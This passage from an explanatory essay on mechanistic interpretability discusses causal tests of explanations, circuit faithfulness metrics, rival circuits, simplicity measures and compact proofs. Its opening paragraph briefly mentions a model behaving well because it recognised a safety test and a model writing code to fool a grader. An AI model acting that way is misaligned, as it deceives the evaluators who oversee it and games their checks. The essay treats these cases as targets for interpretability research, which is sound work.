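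This result may not carry over to harder cases, for several reasons. The test used only behaviours whose causes a prompt edit can reveal, but researchers most need these tools where no such edit is available. For example, they may want to know whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a safety test. Varying how realistic the test looks would answer this in principle, but it's very hard to build a realistic test in which a model could do serious harm. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the post about the work, adds that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. More sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation for a tool to find. Many practical uses also involve detecting what a model knew or believed, which is useful even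 without showing that it caused the behaviour.

The same researchers call the result discouraging for the harder cases and advise treating causal claims that rest on these tools as only suggestive. That advice seems right for ranking too. An agent that has read "min and max" in a model's activations has good reason to test the parameter names, but it should not rank that hypothesis first until it has run the test.

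Testing explanations may be harder than proposing them. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with a natural-language autoencoder, described each one to two older Claude models without giving its cause, and asked for their best guesses. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four well-chosen cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a list of candidates often contains roughly the right explanation and that the hard part is picking it out.

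### Causes that an ablation misses

Intervening on a real cause sometimes leaves the effect unchanged. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which describes a programming language for causal diagrams, gives an example of what philosophers call preemption, using three simple units named after a general, a major and a private. The general's signal makes the private fire, but without it the major's signal would have done so. Testing only whether the private would have fired without the general would therefore wrongly rule out the general as the cause.

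In GPT-2 small, backup name movers take over when an experimenter disables the regular name movers. An agent that ablated the regular heads and saw only a small drop in performance might therefore conclude that they contributed little to the answer, even though they do most of the copying on an ordinary run.

Woodward's account can deal with this, provided that the experimenter holds the other route fixed. They can store the backup heads' activations from an ordinary run, then keep those heads at the stored values while ablating the regular name movers. If performance now collapses, the network normally relies on the regular name movers, even though ablating them alone shows that it can perform the task without them. Researchers should therefore specify whether they are claiming that the network needs a head or that it normally uses it, because otherwise they could reject a true hypothesis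 by applying the wrong test.

A related problem arises when two heads are both active and either alone would be enough to produce the right answer. Mueller points out that disabling one component at a time will miss both. Disabling them together would reveal them, but ten candidate heads make 45 pairs and over a thousand possible combinations. It is easier to start with a run that gives the wrong answer, because the text or the activations have been disrupted, and restore one head's activation from a run that gives the right answer. If that recovers the right answer, the head is enough on its own, even though disabling it did no harm. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, endorse both disabling and restoring components for this reason.

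Chains of causes can also mislead. Mueller borrows a philosopher's example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component can influence a second component that influences the output, even though changing the first does not change the output.

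This affects which hypotheses an agent can confirm. Earlier researchers had traced how the small model Pythia 70M continues numbered lists, keeping only features that affected the next token. Their circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but no features that explained its activation. Mueller repeated the analysis with that activation as the effect to explain. It depended on features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers, which in turn fed into features for increasing sequences. So "detects increasing sequences of numbers" could correctly describe a feature's role and still score badly in a test that measures only effects on the final output.

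### Activations that never occur naturally

Interventions can also produce effects that reveal little about how the network normally works. Steering a feature hard enough gives the network activations unlike any it has processed before, and its response may have nothing to do with what the feature normally does. In the DAFI experiments on Gemma 2 2B, scores for the steered text fell once the steering strength passed 2, and at 3 or more the model mostly repeated itself. The intervention did cause the repetition, but "promotes repetition" would be a poor description of the feature.

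It is hard to tell when an edit has gone too far. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the range of differences they had observed between ordinary prompts. But each of their comparison groups contained at most eleven prompts, whose activations can differ in at most ten independent directions. Activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so almost any edit would have failed this test. A more practical safeguard is to record how strongly a feature activates on a large sample of ordinary text and keep its activation within that range when steering.

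Even a moderate edit can mislead if it targets a direction that mixes two unrelated things. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem, now known as the subspace patching illusion, in a paper published in 2024. For example, suppose a toy network takes a number x as input and stores three activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first activation carries x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

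Now suppose an experimenter suspects that x is stored along a direction made of the first two activations in equal parts. When x = 1, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. When x = 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. Patching the suspected direction from the second run into the first raises the first two activations by 2 each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if x had been 5.

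The patch is a complete success by the usual standard, but it doesn't show how the network gets its answer. It took information from the first activation and moved it onto a route that the network never uses. Such directions are most likely to turn up when a program searches for the direction with the largest effect. Makelov and colleagues found examples in real models, including one on the Mary and John task.

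Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations anyone would want to accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to how the directions had been trained and evaluated. Their reply weakens the definition more than the warning, because the toy network does pass the patching test for the wrong reason. One check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect later components, then patch again. In the toy network, this leaves only the second activation, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. If Wu and colleagues are right, failing this check should prompt further tests rather than immediate rejection.

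### Which claims need an intervention

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence using Pearl's three-level ladder of causation. Observations show that two things occur together. Interventions show what a change does, on average, over the prompts tested. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in one particular case. Suppose a direction is active whenever a model refuses a request. Someone could then predict refusals from the activations. If adding the direction makes the model refuse, someone could also use it to control refusal. Neither result shows that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to refuse, or that it needs the direction to refuse.

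In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed, often because of common verbs such as "encodes". A language model trained on such papers will probably write the same way, so an agent's statement that "this feature encodes refusal" needs to be restated as a definite claim before anyone ranks it.

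They consider counterfactuals largely unverifiable without further assumptions, which seems too pessimistic for networks. A researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with an edit and once without, whereas a doctor can never learn how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. The researcher still has to choose what to hold fixed, as in the case of the backup heads.

For claims about a feature's effects, evidence from an intervention should outrank any amount of correlational evidence. Amplifying a feature a few times will show whether it promotes affectionate words or the names of animals, which a thousand more passages that activate it may not reveal. InterpAgent's default ranking leaves out interventions, so it can't choose between such explanations. Claims about circuits also need interventions, on several components and with possible backup components held fixed.

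Changing a feature does not help test a claim about what activates it. Ablating the "so far" feature could show how it affects the prediction of the next word, but would not help choose between its two descriptions. A sample of ordinary text is the best evidence about which inputs activate a feature and how often. When two candidates fit the sample equally well, as "Tom" and "Tom after 'Hello'" did, a researcher can test them by changing the text. Correlation can also be enough for a practical purpose. A feature that reliably activates before a model writes insecure code would make a good alarm even if it contributed nothing to the code, as long as the correlation held on new tasks.

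## Faithfulness metrics for circuits, and rivals that score the same

Because a circuit claim covers a group of components rather than a single head, researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the circuit can still do the task. The result is a faithfulness score, the most common basis for preferring one circuit to another.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

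On the Mary and John task, the usual measure of performance is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Let F(M) be its average for the full network, and F(C) its average for the circuit with everything else ablated. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The circuit performs about as well as the network.
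- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of components in the circuit, where ∖K means that the experimenter disables those components too. The circuit and the network fail in the same ways.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there is a set K of other components for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large. Each component makes a difference, at least once some others are out of action.

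Faithfulness is not enough, because a circuit that left out the backup name movers could match the network on ordinary sentences and still be incomplete. If an experimenter disabled the regular name movers in both, the network would partly recover and the circuit would not. The definition of minimality includes the set K because removing a backup head changes little until the regular heads have been removed. Nobody checks every K, since a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets.

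Expressing faithfulness as a proportion makes it easier to compare across tasks. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use a version that also subtracts F(∅), the score with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the circuit alone 3.0 and the fully ablated network 0.5. Faithfulness is then (3.0 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.83. Dividing 3.0 by 3.5 would give 0.86, but by that method an empty circuit would score 0.14 instead of 0.

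Now suppose the experimenter keeps the same circuit and changes only what replaces the ablated activations. (These numbers are invented.)

| Replacement | Full network | Circuit | Everything ablated | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over sentences with other names | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Activations from a sentence in which Mary is the giver | 3.5 | 1.0 | −3.5 | 0.64 |
| Zeros | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.26 |

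In the second row, the ablated components push towards "John", so the circuit has to overcome them. In the third row, the zeros also remove information which the circuit may depend on and which every sentence shares, such as the fact that a name comes next.

### How far the score moves in practice

Scores for real circuits vary even more. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the network's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored it with other reasonable methods and got results from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections, which is closer to what the original hypothesis describes, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference in favor of the right name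 was larger than the whole network's.

The faithfulness score even depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's result by the network's. Suppose the network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 90%, while dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. Scores for single sentences also varied widely in the real data, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a respectable average and still misdescribe many individual cases.

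Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. The choice of method still affects results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping only a circuit's connections with keeping every outgoing connection from any component that sends one of them. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher on the second, looser test.

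There may be no single correct ablation, as a tiny network in Miller and colleagues' study shows. A compiler wrote the network's weights from a known program, which computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which does not depend on what the characters are. Replacing its activation with one from another text leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information, so the connection looks essential. Here too, the ablation supplies the foil, so both results are correct but concern different tasks. Only the task tested by setting the activation to zero includes working out the position.

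An agent therefore has to score all its candidates with the same ablation, chosen to fit the question. It should also report how much the scores vary between sentences.

### Pass marks and benchmarks

A faithfulness of 0.83 does not tell anyone whether to accept the circuit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail:

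- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the network as the reverse. Formally, |P(circuit scores higher) − ½| < ε, where ε is a small tolerance.
- Independence: once the experimenter ablates the circuit, the scores of what remains are statistically unrelated to the full network's.
- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit matters more than removing one from a random path that the experimenter has added to it.

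The tests covered six circuits. The two that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained networks. Of these, the circuit for repeating earlier text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the circuit for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The Mary and John circuit and the circuit for comparing years failed all three.

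These tests can be too strict. A circuit that scores slightly below the network on every example fails the equivalence test, however small the gap. The minimality test removes one connection at a time, so it can mark a connection as unnecessary just because another one backs it up. The tests can also be too lenient, because a circuit passes unless the data reveal a fault, and a small dataset is less likely to reveal one. Shi and colleagues found that the discovered circuits were far from random, though removing 20% of the connections from two of them had little effect.

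MIB takes a different approach and compares the methods that find circuits. It fixes the ablation for each example and asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a share k of the connections, the two metrics are:

CPR (circuit performance ratio) = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD (circuit-model distance) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

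A high CPR means a method finds components that help with the task. A low CMD means its circuits behave like the network, including where the network does badly. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 would raise both, which is good for CPR and bad for CMD.

The method with the best average score estimates each connection's importance by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Methods that picked whole components scored between 0.24 and 0.36, partly because each component brings many connections with it. A simpler gradient method scored 0.03 when it used the benchmark's kind of ablation and 0.28 when it ablated with averages instead, so the ranking depends partly on how well a method's ablation matches the benchmark's.

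MIB also includes a network trained to contain a known circuit. Patching every connection in turn gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small, 0.02, but on the network with the known circuit, this method ranked a real connection above a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for the random control. These results come from different networks, and Mueller and colleagues ran the method on fewer examples because it is so slow. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a faithful circuit is the right one.

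### Testing what the parts do

Faithfulness depends only on which components are in the circuit, so two hypotheses that name the same 26 heads always get the same score, even if they assign those heads entirely different functions. To distinguish them, a researcher has to turn each description into predictions about interventions. There are two well-known ways to do this.

For example, suppose a network computes 17 + 25 by adding the ones digits and, because the result is at least 10, carrying a one to the tens. The hypothesis is that one part of an activation holds the carry and nothing else.

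Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It tests whether the information that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant really is irrelevant:

1. The researcher writes down which components matter and what information each one passes on.
2. Working back from the output, a program finds, for each of these components, another input that agrees on that information. For components that supposedly don't matter, any input will do.
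3. The program replaces each component's activation with its activation on the other input, making a separate choice for every route through the network.
4. The researcher checks how much of the original performance survives.

Here the program could take the carry from 38 + 14, which also carries a one. If the hypothesis is right, the answer stays at 42. If the answer changes, the activation held something else that the network uses.

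The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues note that this often makes the full method impractical. The method also has a loophole, because a hypothesis that every component passes on everything about the input permits no swaps and so can't fail. A pass should therefore count for more when the hypothesis allowed many swaps.

Causal abstraction also predicts changes. Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks from earlier work on when one causal model is a simplified version of another. The researcher writes the proposed procedure as a small causal model and says which part of the network corresponds to each variable. A program then makes the same interchange intervention on both. In MIB's example, it takes the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, and inserts it into 17 + 25. The procedure now gives 32 instead of 42, so the network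 should too. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs on which the procedure and the network give the same output after the intervention.

Researchers seldom know in advance where a variable is stored. Distributed alignment search, also from Geiger and colleagues, uses training to find directions in the activations that make the interventions succeed. On multiple-choice questions in MIB, it located the position of the right answer in Gemma 2 2B with 96% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 76% for the best individual neurons and 57% for sparse autoencoder features. For the carry, it reached only 66% in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and no method beat chance in Gemma. These results make the carrying hypothesis look doubtful, but the search may have allowed only too simple a kind of storage. Allowing more complicated kinds also has a drawback.

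### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual search methods return one circuit per task, on the assumption that a single mechanism performs it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

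They ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that reproduced the network perfectly. Next, they looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations, and found about 536 readings per circuit, or some 45,500 in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two procedures for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

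The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. No network in the size comparison had just one reading.

Many of these rivals probably conflict less than the totals suggest. Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in parts that do nothing. Two interpretations of a neuron can also differ only in where they set a threshold. A neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it reads as OR if the threshold is between 0 and 1, and as AND if it is between 1 and 2. The two readings give different logic diagrams, but someone who knew that the neuron adds would not need to choose between them.

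In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found rival circuits in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for the Mary and John task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. With everything else set to zero, both circuits ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20 such circuits.

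Chen and colleagues conclude that many different mechanisms support the task in normal operation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that many circuits can pass the test. The first two circuits shared twice the roughly 46 connections expected by chance, despite the penalty. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits also did the task with over 90% accuracy on their own.

They reduced these 11 to three, which form a single path through attention head 10.7 and still get 86.7% right. This head is one of the two negative name movers, which lower the probability of the names they attend to. With most of its inputs set to zero, it can't attend selectively, so it probably spreads its attention evenly and lowers the probability of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If so, the path's success depends on the ablation, and the path would be a poor account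 of how the intact network gets its answer.

### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction seems better protected, because a rival has to predict the results of interventions as well as ordinary outputs. But the researcher also chooses the map, the function that re-expresses an activation before the program swaps part of it. Distributed alignment search normally restricts this map to rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

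They proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a flexible enough map can match any procedure for a task to any network that performs it. The most important condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. For every possible swap, the map can then encode the answer the procedure would give and send the swapped activation to one that produces that answer. The network doesn't need to contain the procedure's steps, because the map supplies them.

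The experiments bear this out. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a procedure that determines the order of the names before choosing one. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on held-out sentences even when the models had random weights and could not do the task at all. With a rotation, it came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, and rose during training roughly as the model's own performance did. (One procedure for a simpler task stayed at about 50% even with a non-linear map, probably because the map was too small.)

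Allowing only linear maps is therefore sensible, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no competent English model follows, in which a masculine subject takes "is" and a feminine one takes "are". A model's activations contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the verb towards the plural. A linear map can combine the two so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. The swap worked in Pythia 1B with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

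The same kind of map also seemed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. Removing the two directions it used lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them, although it may have been compensating for the loss. A more damaging result is that the map could also make the carry change the answer by amounts other than ten. The test would confirm those procedures too, so passing it is no reason to believe that the model carries ones.

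### Underdetermination

Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine which theory to accept. It has two forms, both associated with W. V. Quine. The first is that we always test a hypothesis together with background assumptions, so we can save it from any failed prediction by changing those assumptions. The map is such an assumption. Someone whose procedure fails an interchange test can always blame the map and try a more flexible one. The 2025 theorem shows that if there is no limit on the map's flexibility, this will work for any procedure that solves the task.

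In the other form, two theories may conflict and still make the same predictions about every possible observation. Méloux and colleagues give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin gave two replies in 1991. The first was that theories are equivalent only relative to the instruments and background knowledge of the time, so a later discovery can break a tie. The second was that evidence can support one theory better than another with the same consequences, because some support is indirect. Continental drift, for instance, implies both that regions once had different climates and that the magnetism of their old rocks points in unexpected directions. Evidence about the rocks supports the theory, and through it the claim about climates, even though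 that claim implies nothing about magnetism.

Both replies apply well to networks. Researchers can inspect every activation, so two circuits that tie on outputs have usually tied only on the experiments somebody chose to run. Support can also be indirect. If a head copies names in many other kinds of sentence, that favours a circuit in which it copies "Mary" over one in which it does something specific to this task.

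Broader tests do seem to reduce the number of rival circuits. Chen and colleagues used another search method to find circuits that only had to choose the right name, and the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections. When the circuits had to match the network's probabilities for every token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Agents could also follow *Parasite Features* and include a procedure that nobody believes, such as the rule linking gender to plural verbs. If that procedure passes, the map is too flexible, and passing is weak evidence for the other candidates.

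Some circuits that score the same may describe the same mechanism, so an agent may not need to choose between them. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits looked different, but those found on rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token-frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a difference, since they did so in small networks trained to follow two separate rules. An agent with several such circuits should report the shared part and say that the rest varies from one search to the next.

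Two descriptions at different levels can also both be true, such as "this neuron adds" and "this neuron is above zero when either input is true". The agent can report both if each follows from the same account of the activations. It can't do so when one candidate implies that the network carries a one and another implies that it doesn't. It then has to find an experiment for which the candidates predict different results, or admit that it can't tell which is right. Méloux and colleagues considered breaking such ties by choosing the sparsest circuit, but in their networks this still left more than one explanation.

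## How simplicity is measured and when it deserves weight

When several explanations pass the same tests, the usual advice is to take the simplest. An agent can't follow this advice until someone decides what to count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures:

- Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, such as heads or features.
- Conciseness is its description length, the number of bits it takes to state the explanation to someone with a given background knowledge.
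- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Parsimony and description length can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose one proposed circuit in GPT-2 small has three heads, each with its own rule that takes 50 bits to state, and a rival has twelve heads that all follow a single 50-bit rule. Parsimony favours the first because it has fewer heads. But specifying which of the model's 144 heads are in the circuit takes 19 bits for three heads and 57 for twelve, so the first circuit has a description length of 169 bits and the second 107.

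Kolmogorov complexity can disagree with both the number of parts and the number of bits. The weights of an untrained network look like noise, so listing them takes millions of bits. But they usually come from a random-number generator, and a short program containing the generator and its starting value can reproduce them all. The network is therefore very simple by this measure, even though reading the program doesn't show how the network behaves. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which compress data without making it easier to understand. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so in practice a designer has to choose between counting parts and counting bits.

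### Paying for words and for mistakes

Without a simplicity criterion, no explanation could outrank a network's computational trace, the perfectly accurate list of every calculation it performs on an input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the trace amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the output it does for that input. For GPT-2 small, the trace would contain roughly 250 million arithmetic operations per token. It compresses nothing, and the trace for one sentence doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do with the next.

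At the other extreme, "this feature sometimes activates" is very short and leaves everything unexplained. A two-part code puts a price on both failings. It adds the bits needed to state a description to the bits needed to list the tokens on which the description is wrong. If there are k exceptions among n tokens, the total is

total bits = description bits + log₂(number of ways to choose k tokens from n)

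Stating k takes a few more bits, but that number hardly differs between candidates. For example, one description might take 40 bits and be wrong on 1% of tokens, while another takes 100 bits and is wrong on 0.2%. A good language model needs very roughly one bit per character to encode English, so these descriptions might be seven and seventeen words long.

| Tokens | Description | Exceptions | Bits to list exceptions | Total bits |
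|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Short (40 bits) | 10 | 78 | 118 |
| 1,000 | Long (100 bits) | 2 | 19 | 119 |
| 10,000 | Short (40 bits) | 100 | 803 | 843 |
| 10,000 | Long (100 bits) | 20 | 205 | 305 |

At 1,000 tokens the two descriptions are practically tied. Each additional 1,000 tokens adds about 81 bits to the short description's total and 21 to the long one's. The short description's 60-bit saving on wording stays the same, so brevity matters less as evidence accumulates.

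This is Bayes' rule in another notation. The length of the description corresponds to the prior, the exceptions correspond to the likelihood, and each extra bit halves a candidate's probability. The one-bit lead at 1,000 tokens gives the short description odds of about two to one.

By the same arithmetic, a length penalty can outweigh all the evidence from a small test. InterpAgent tries each description on 24 texts. Listing the exceptions among 24 results never takes more than about 21 bits, so a 60-bit difference in length would decide the ranking before the agent ran any tests. To use a two-part code, an agent needs either thousands of ordinary tokens or a much weaker length penalty.

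Rare features are another problem. If a feature activates on one token in 1,000, the description "never activates" has only ten exceptions in 10,000 tokens. Encoding them takes 111 bits, so this useless description would rank above both descriptions in the table. A candidate explains something only if its total is lower than that of "never activates".

The code also treats exceptions as if they had no pattern. If all 100 of the short description's exceptions contained "to date", three more words would cover them, and the agent should add those words instead of using 803 bits to list the exceptions.

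### What justifies a preference for simplicity

One justification for preferring simple explanations is the Bayesian argument that favoured Copernicus over Ptolemy. It penalises an explanation for flexibility, meaning how many different observations it could fit, and not for length. "Something to do with time" is short but flexible, while a long description with precise conditions may rule out nearly everything. The argument therefore doesn't support a rule that deducts points for every word.

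A second justification concerns prediction. In 1994, the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober drew attention to a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who had found a way to estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from the same source:

Akaike score = log-likelihood of the best fit − number of adjustable parameters

Suppose a model with two adjustable parameters fits some data with a log-likelihood of −50, and one with six reaches −47. Subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −52 and −53, so the simpler model should predict slightly better. With ten times as much data and the same quality of fit, the scores would be about −502 and −476, and the complex model would be clearly favored, because the penalty stays fixed as the evidence grows, as it does with the two-part code.

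Akaike's result has a clear rationale, because extra parameters let a model fit noise. But it concerns predictive accuracy, so a model known to be false can still have the best score. It's also hard to apply to a sentence, which has no adjustable parameters. The nearest equivalent may be the freedom an agent had while writing the sentence. Even a short label has had many chances to fit noise if the agent reworded it over 45 rounds.

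Neither argument removes the dependence on language. "Expressions for the time up to now, such as 'so far', 'thus far' and 'to date'" is much longer than "the phrase 'so far'", but "synonyms of 'hitherto'" means nearly the same thing in three words. Which description is simpler therefore depends on whether the language has a convenient word. For Kolmogorov complexity, a theorem limits this dependence, since switching programming languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, the size of a program that translates between them. But that amount can easily exceed the 60 bits separating two labels.

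A designer can at least choose one language for measuring length before testing starts, for example by having the same language model measure every candidate. The length penalty should also be light if a language model judge scores the candidates, because such judges can misapply long labels, which already favours short ones.

### Choosing a dictionary of features

Description length has had one notable use in interpretability, as a measure of a sparse autoencoder's simplicity. Researchers normally judge that simplicity by how few features are active at once, which is a form of parsimony. In 2024, Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed counting the bits needed to describe each activation instead.

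The two measures come apart as the dictionary of features grows. Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features uses 20 of them per token, and one of a million uses 12, with equally accurate results. The larger dictionary is sparser. But it takes 210 bits to say which 12 of a million features are active, against 138 bits for 20 of a thousand. If each feature's strength takes another 8 bits, the totals are 306 and 298, so the smaller dictionary gives the shorter description. (I have left out the cost of the dictionary itself, which would favour the smaller one further.)

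Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this change solved three problems. It discouraged autoencoders from splitting one feature into many narrower ones, gave a principled way to choose the size of the dictionary, and made the explanation unique. The claim of uniqueness needs qualification, because Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that features from large dictionaries often break down into features from smaller ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Description length can select the most economical dictionary, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses those features, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi still regard finding features that matter causally as an open problem.

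### Compact proofs

A more demanding approach measures how much calculation an explanation saves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations into proofs that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. A better explanation should guarantee a higher share with the same amount of calculation, or the same share with less.

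Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the one just below it, and copies what it attends to. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to varying degrees. Three of these strategies show the trade-off.

| Proof | What it relies on | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
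|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing; it runs every input | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The network's separate paths, which let it check only simplified sequences | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | The whole explanation | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The brute-force proof repeats the computational trace for all 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The shortest proof gives a much weaker bound because the explanation is only approximately true of the network.

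The proof sets whatever an explanation leaves out to the values that would reduce accuracy most. This is a stricter test than the ablations used to compute faithfulness scores, and it prevents anyone from choosing replacement values that make the explanation look better. Among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

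### Two explanations of group multiplication

Compact proofs have also helped with the dispute that Ayonrinde and Jaburi used to motivate their framework. It concerns a network with one hidden layer that combines rearrangements of five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another always has the same effect as a single rearrangement, which the network has to output when given the two. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

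In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network multiplies matrices. The matrices come from a representation, which assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its inputs, multiplies them and compares the product with all 120 possible answers, and the right answer gets the highest score.

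The evidence looked strong. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the hidden activations. When they removed the larger representation's product, the network did worse than random guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They argued that the neurons work with cosets, which are sets such as "all rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5". A neuron adds one number that depends on the first input to another that depends on the second. The two numbers cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's coset, so an active neuron rules that coset out. Twenty-five such facts, one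 for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify the answer.

This account had good evidence too. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the two contributions cancel. Hidden neurons in these networks turn negative values into zero. When Stander and colleagues changed them to output the absolute value instead, the network's loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect. They also showed that counting shared cosets would produce the pattern in the logits that Chughtai and colleagues had attributed to matrices.

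Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons combine. They combine through a small set of points that the matrices rearrange. With four objects, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron. With five, the simplest case is five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. In that case, the network has a neuron for each ordered pair of points, 25 in all. The sum of their contributions depends only on how a proposed answer differs from the right one, so a network that follows this scheme exactly and gets one input right gets all 14,400 right.

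The proof uses that symmetry:

1. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It runs this network once to find the margin by which the right answer wins.
3. It calculates how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must get these right.

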